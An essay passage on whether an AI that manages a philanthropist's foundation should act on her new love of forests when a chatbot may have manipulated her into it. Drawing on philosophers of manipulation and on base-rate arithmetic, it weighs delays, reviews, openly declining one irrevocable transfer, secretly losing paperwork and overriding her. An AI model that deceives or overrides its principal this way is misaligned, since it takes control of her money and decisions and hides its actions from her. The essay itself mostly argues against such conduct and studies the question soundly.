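The log is mainly evidence for the first. For the second, the AI needs to know what explains the change. If Mara's letters show that she was visiting old forests months before she installed the chatbot, she may still have a serious complaint against its developers, but their actions explain little of her love of forests.

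The third is a moral claim, so no log or detector could establish it. It is easy to overlook because the results of manipulation seem tainted if manipulation is wrong. Whether they are tainted depends partly on what makes manipulation wrong.

### Does manipulation spoil the value it produces?

The usual answer is that manipulation undermines autonomy. If so, a manipulated value is not fully the person's own, and the AI has a reason to discount it. The philosopher Sarah Buss rejects this answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Buss argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. Buss also argues that it wouldn't be rational for an autonomous person to refuse all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. The main example is romantic love, which people may be unable to cultivate without some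 manipulation.

Defenders of the usual answer can reply that false beliefs and pressure do reduce autonomy, because they make it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen. This works well for a traveller who goes to the wrong station because of a lie, but less well for Mara, because the chatbot changed her ends and left her fully able to pursue the new ones. To show that the chatbot reduced her autonomy, defenders would have to show that her new ends aren't really hers, which is what the appeal to autonomy was supposed to explain.

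The encyclopedia also describes a case in which manipulation seems to support autonomy. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Most people would probably say that Irving was justified, though it would have been better to find another way. A defender of the autonomy view could say that he reduced her autonomy briefly but increased it overall.

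A manipulated resolution doesn't always deserve less weight. Suppose an AI that books Tonya's travel discovers that Irving exaggerated how ill her sister would become with worry. The AI shouldn't give more weight to Tonya's wish to return, or offer her a ticket, just because of that discovery. She had her own reasons for leaving, and they are as good as they were before Irving said anything.

The difference between Tonya and Mara seems better explained by what Tonya's resolution is based on now than by the fact that she had made it before. If it is based on what her partner did to her, Irving's trick hardly matters. Irving did return Tonya to an earlier decision, while the chatbot led Mara away from hers, but a rule that favoured earlier decisions would also count against the friend who gave Mara good arguments.

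On other accounts, manipulation is wrong because of how the manipulator treats the target. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use a person's own ability to act on reasons to serve the manipulator's ends. This applies even to Irving, who imposes on Tonya the end of sticking to her plan. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds the welfare-based objection that manipulation replaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders, who probably know less about them. If either objection is correct, Mara has been wronged. But both also apply to an AI that responds by setting her wishes aside, because the AI is also an outsider and would again be imposing an end on her.

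Many people in medical ethics think that manipulated consent is invalid, which seems to be a counterexample. But treating the consent as invalid protects a patient from a surgeon who manipulated them into agreeing to an operation, whereas Mara's AI would be using the same idea to hold her to a cause she has given up. The comparison is closer if the money for forests would go to the chatbot's owner, because her instruction would then give the manipulator something, as the patient's consent does.

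### Gibert and Cohen on whether manipulation is wrong at all

Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference, never merely because it is manipulation. Parmer (2024) quotes and criticises this view in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. Gibert's examples include a saleswoman who shows a customer expensive suits first so that he will pay more for a sweater, and a basketball player who taunts an opponent for playing it safe so that she will take bad risks. Both make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither does anything wrong. She also thinks a negotiator does nothing wrong by exploiting a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender, since nobody owes the hostage taker an apology.

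Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is wrong unless something justifies it. Many people do object to such tactics in sport and sales, and where the tactics are acceptable, the conventions of the activity may explain why. Parmer also objects that Gibert has no general theory of the rights in question. In one example, Molly wants to date Tom, who is not tall. She tells him, truthfully, that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled, which looks to Parmer like a right brought in to save the theory.

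Parmer is right that Gibert's view needs a list of rights, but even a complete list wouldn't tell Mara's AI which values to trust. Mara may love forests only because she fears losing her relatives' affection, yet it is unclear what right they infringed, since nobody is entitled to affection on demand. And if her friend had secretly read her diary to find out which doubts to answer, the friend would have violated her privacy, but the arguments would have been just as good.

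Shlomo Cohen goes further than Gibert, arguing in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that none of the features that might make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. The paper also argues that manipulation isn't inherently bad, because people need it as a "social lubricant" when reasoning with each other would fail or make things worse. *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen 2025) adds that manipulation often helps people to be polite and to protect each other's privacy. A host who steers the conversation away from a guest's divorce might be an example.

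It seems fair to object that Cohen uses "manipulation" more broadly than most people, who usually mean to criticise an influence when they call it manipulative. But even if there is a moral presumption against manipulation, it applies to what the influencer did, and the AI needs a further argument to extend it to what Mara now cares about.

Perhaps it matters simply that another agent was in control. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) surveys theories on which being subject to someone else's will significantly affects our freedom and moral responsibility. On such a theory, Mara might be less free if the chatbot made her love forests than if a fever did. For her AI, the difference is mostly practical, because a fever ends, while the chatbot may still be talking to her every evening and its owner may want her money.

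### Good reasons found later

A value acquired in a bad way can later gain better support. In *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a child who plays chess only because an adult gives the child candy for playing and more for winning. While candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. But with luck, the child will come to enjoy the analysis, imagination and competition that chess involves. Cheating would then defeat the child's own purpose, because it can't provide any of those things.

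This suggests a way for Mara's AI to test the relatives' influence. If all she wants is their approval, a certificate saying she has saved a forest will satisfy her as much as a living forest would. If she cares about the forest, she will want to know a year later whether the trees are still standing, and she will be upset if the charity has lied. The AI could notice which questions she asks about the grants, especially those her relatives will never hear of.

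However, the test shows only that the value is now real, and a cult member may also care sincerely about what the cult worships. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) attributes to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt the view that free will depends only on how a person's mind is organised at the time of action. If the same were true of values, how Mara came to care about forests would not matter once she cared about them in the right way. The standard objection is that a skilful enough manipulator could organise someone's mind in the right way, and many people find it hard to believe that the victim would be free.

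An AI doesn't have to resolve that dispute. It can treat a value's bad origin as a reason to check what supports the value now, rather than as permanently discrediting it. It should check whether Mara has spent time away from the influencer, has heard the case for relief, and still cares about forests. Someone who has kept a value after a real opportunity to reject it has a much better claim to it than someone who acquired it last week.

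The AI shouldn't require her to state her reasons, though. In *Beyond Words*, Ebels-Duggan (2017) argues, much as L. A. Paul does, that direct experience can give people reasons they can't fully communicate to anyone who hasn't had it. That can be true even of values that began with manipulation. If her relatives nagged her into visiting a forest and she loved it, she may have an excellent reason to value the forest that she can't put into words.

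### How often a suspicion would be right

The AI also has to consider how likely its suspicion is to be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that manipulation causes 5% of large value changes, and that a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the others. That detector would be good compared with those researchers have tested on borderline messages. The results for 1,000 value changes depend heavily on the base rate, the share that manipulation caused.

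| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Changes caused by manipulation | 50 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 240 |
| Other changes | 950 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged by mistake | 95 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 77% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. It flags manipulated changes eight times as often as others, so a flag multiplies the odds of manipulation by eight. At a base rate of 5%, that turns odds of 1 to 19 into 8 to 19, so manipulation is still the less likely explanation. A second flag from an equally good detector would raise the probability to 77%, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. A second program that read the same log and reacted to the same sad messages about Mara's father would add much less.

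Nobody knows the real base rate, and it would be hard to measure. Researchers would have to agree on what counts as manipulation and find cases where they knew what had caused the change. Users' regrets won't reveal many such cases, so the zero that Sharma and colleagues found for distorted value judgements is consistent with either a base rate near zero or a much higher one.

Researchers can calculate the base rate from the number of flags only if they already know the detector's error rates quite precisely. With the detector above and a base rate of 5%, 13.5% of all changes would be flagged. But if the detector's false alarm rate were really 13.5% instead of 10%, the same share would be flagged even if nobody had manipulated anyone. Researchers can measure the error rates only on cases whose causes they know.

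The average would also be a poor guide to Mara. She controls a lot of money, so manipulating her is worth more effort than manipulating most people. But people who run foundations also have their minds changed by the many honest advocates they meet. The rate could rise quickly if persuasion by AI became cheaper, or fall if companies adopted better safeguards. And Mara may make only two or three changes this large in her life, too few for her AI to learn from.

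### When "manipulated" means "mistaken"

With so much uncertainty, an AI might judge by the result and suspect manipulation whenever someone adopts a strange or harmful value. People judge each other this way too. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that free markets reward businesses for luring people into bad decisions. According to The New York Review of Books, they attribute much of people's financial insecurity to such decisions.

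In *Cinnabon, Caskets, Catfood, and the Tyranny of Experts*, on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Sarah Skwire objects that the book shows contempt for the choices of people poorer than its authors. One of the book's examples is a funeral director who arranges the coffins so that customers will choose the "Monaco", which has a polished finish and a quilted velvet lining. Skwire thinks the authors simply find this coffin tacky. She compares them to the people who criticised London's poor, around 1913, for spending up to a tenth of their household budget on funeral insurance. Those critics called it extravagance without finding out that the families knew they were likely to lose a child and thought a pauper's funeral lacked dignity and respect.

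The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in The New Rambler's *A Phool and His Money* that people make many apparently bad choices to express an identity or send a signal to others. A teenager may start smoking to seem powerful, and years later think of himself as a smoker. Such a choice can look senseless to anyone who considers only its immediate benefits, though these motives don't make smoking wise.

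These objections don't refute Akerlof and Shiller, who also describe specific tactics. The bakery chain Cinnabon, for example, attracted customers with the smell of its rolls while making the calorie figures hard to find. That would be a reason to complain even if every customer was glad to have bought a roll. But Skwire is right that disliking a choice doesn't show that a trick caused it. An AI should first identify the tactic, and should be able to describe it without saying whether the resulting value is good.

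Mara's AI learned what she wanted from years of grants for disaster relief, and its plans and measures of success probably still reflect them. Almost any move towards forests will therefore look like an error to it. If the AI caused the change itself, perhaps through the way it summarised reports from forest charities, it will instead be inclined to accept the change, classifying its own influence as information and a rival's as manipulation.

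One safeguard is to swap forests and relief when describing the evidence to a separate reviewer, and see whether the verdict changes. This works better for threats and suspicious timing than for omitted facts, which a reviewer can't assess without knowing the subject. If the AI may have caused the change, it shouldn't judge whether there was manipulation.

An accusation of manipulation can also be unfair to people who have few other ways to influence anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that children, prisoners and others with little power often resort to manipulation because they can't use more open methods. Earthquake survivors who write to Mara can describe their dead children but have no means of sending her a cost-benefit analysis. A detector that looks for appeals to guilt might flag their letters and accept a consultant's polished proposal.

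### What each response costs

An AI that suspects manipulation can seldom tell whether its suspicion is correct. But it has more options than obeying Mara or ignoring her, and most of them don't require it to know.

| Response | Cost if the change was legitimate | Can Mara undo it? | What the AI needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her what it noticed | Worry, and perhaps needless doubt | Mostly | A specific observation |
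| Supply omitted evidence | A little of her time | Yes | Knowledge that something relevant is missing |
| Suggest a delay | Whatever is lost by waiting | Yes, by refusing | A modest suspicion |
| Ask for outside review | Time and privacy | Not once someone has read her messages | A stronger suspicion, and her agreement |
| Decline one irreversible act | The trouble of arranging it another way | Yes, by doing so | A strong suspicion and a large possible loss |
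| Go on serving the old values | Control of her own foundation | Only for money not yet spent | A firm verdict on all three steps |

Some more illustrative numbers show why the last row is so different. Suppose Mara wants to give the whole endowment to a forest trust by a deed that nobody can revoke. Signing it loses 20 units if someone manipulated her, the manipulation produced her new value, and that value should therefore carry less weight. If any of these three steps fails, waiting a month loses 1 unit, and refusing to serve her new value loses 20.

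If a month's wait would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when the probability that all three steps hold is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Continuing to serve the old values is worthwhile only above 50%. A flag at the lower base rate gives a 30% probability that the first two steps both hold. If the AI is undecided about the third and gives it a 50% probability, the probability of all three is 15%. That is enough to justify a delay but far too low to justify overriding her. At the higher base rate, the probability would be about 39%, which is still too low to override her.

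The threshold for a delay is so low that the AI might reasonably suggest one before every very large irrevocable gift, whether or not a detector has flagged anything. A standing rule would then be better, because nobody would have to accuse anyone of manipulation. Mara could adopt the rule before her values changed, and it would apply equally to gifts for relief. It would need an exception for emergencies, since a month's delay could be too long after an earthquake or when loggers are about to arrive. Influencers could invent emergencies to exploit the exception, so the AI should check the deadline with someone other than the person who reported it.

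A delay also won't help if the chatbot keeps talking to Mara about her father throughout the month, because she will probably be more attached to forests at the end of it. The AI could suggest that she spend some of the month away from the chatbot and talk to people who have nothing to gain from her decision.

An outside reviewer would not share the AI's attachment to the old grants. But if Mara's relatives sit on the foundation's board, sending the case to the board would give it to the people under suspicion. It would be safer for her to name a reviewer in advance. She should also be able to decide which messages the reviewer may read, because those about her father are private.

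Declining to sign the deed is different from preventing the transfer. If the AI tells Mara openly that it won't carry out this one transfer, and why, she can ask a lawyer to do it that afternoon. If it quietly loses the paperwork, it has deceived her, and she can't object to a decision she doesn't know about. Continuing to fund relief against her instructions is worse still, because the AI would be spending her money on something she has rejected. It is hard to see how the AI's own verdict could justify that. The case for overriding her would be stronger if she had asked for it in advance, or if a court had found her unable to manage her affairs.

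### Correcting Mara without manipulating her

Even the mildest response influences Mara, and the AI might manipulate her while trying to undo manipulation. It knows when she is tired, whom she trusts and what makes her feel guilty. It could bring up the chatbot on a day when news of a flood had upset her, or remark that her father had always been proud of the foundation's work in disasters. Even if everything it said were true, it would be exploiting her feelings much as the chatbot did.

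Irving's example doesn't show that this is acceptable, even though the AI would also be trying to return someone to an earlier decision. Irving knew that Tonya was in danger from her partner, while the AI has at most a suspicion that something went wrong, and no right to assume that Mara should go back to relief. Friends may also have more latitude. Greenspan suggests that autonomy is less central in small-scale personal relationships, although it still limits what people may do in them. An AI that manages a foundation's money is in a more formal position, and the same system may be advising thousands of other people.

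The AI can still be kind. If Cohen is right, some tact is useful and does no harm, and it would be cruel to tell a grieving woman bluntly that software has exploited her. The AI can choose a calm moment and gentle words, but it shouldn't choose them because they make her more likely to return to relief.

The AI could take Barnhill's approach and avoid the word "manipulated". It might say instead that the chatbot mentioned forests on 14 of the 16 days when she wrote about missing her father, and on 3 of the other 40 days. It should add any evidence against manipulation, such as her earlier visits to forests, and admit that most suspicions of this kind may be false alarms. It should also tell her that it learned her priorities from the years when she funded relief, and may be biased towards them. It should then drop the subject, because raising it every week after she says she has heard enough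 would be nagging.

### What this means for the six histories

When Mara's friend has persuaded her, the AI should carry out her instructions, subject to any standing rule about irrevocable gifts. It should do the same after her month in the forest. A wait before the largest gifts would be useful in that case too, because a love that lasts after she returns to ordinary life is less likely to be a passing mood.

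The AI should respond to the campaigner's influence with evidence. It can show Mara what the same money does after an earthquake, explain why it is showing her this, and leave the decision to her. It should respond the same way when a relief agency tells her only about its successes.

In the video feed case, the AI can explain that the app chose films to keep her watching. The AI can also suggest that she start with small grants to forests, so she can learn what the work involves before she commits the rest. She loses little by starting small if her new value is sound, and she can change course if it isn't.

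The relatives are harder to deal with because Mara already knows what they did, and telling her again might only embarrass her. The AI could ask her in private what she would do if the relatives would never find out. A standing delay would also help, since she could truthfully tell them that the foundation's rules don't allow her to decide yet. If she has come to care about forests for their own sake, she will still want to fund them when the month is over.

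The chatbot justifies the strongest response. The AI should tell Mara about the pattern in the log, suggest a break from the chatbot, and offer a review by someone she trusts. If she orders an irrevocable gift to a trust that the chatbot's owner controls, the AI could reasonably decline to make that transfer while continuing to make ordinary grants to other forest charities. Suppose that six months later she has stopped using the chatbot, talked about her father with people who knew him, and read the case for relief. If she still wants to save old forests, the AI should help her, even though it may never find out whether she would have cared about them without the chatbot.
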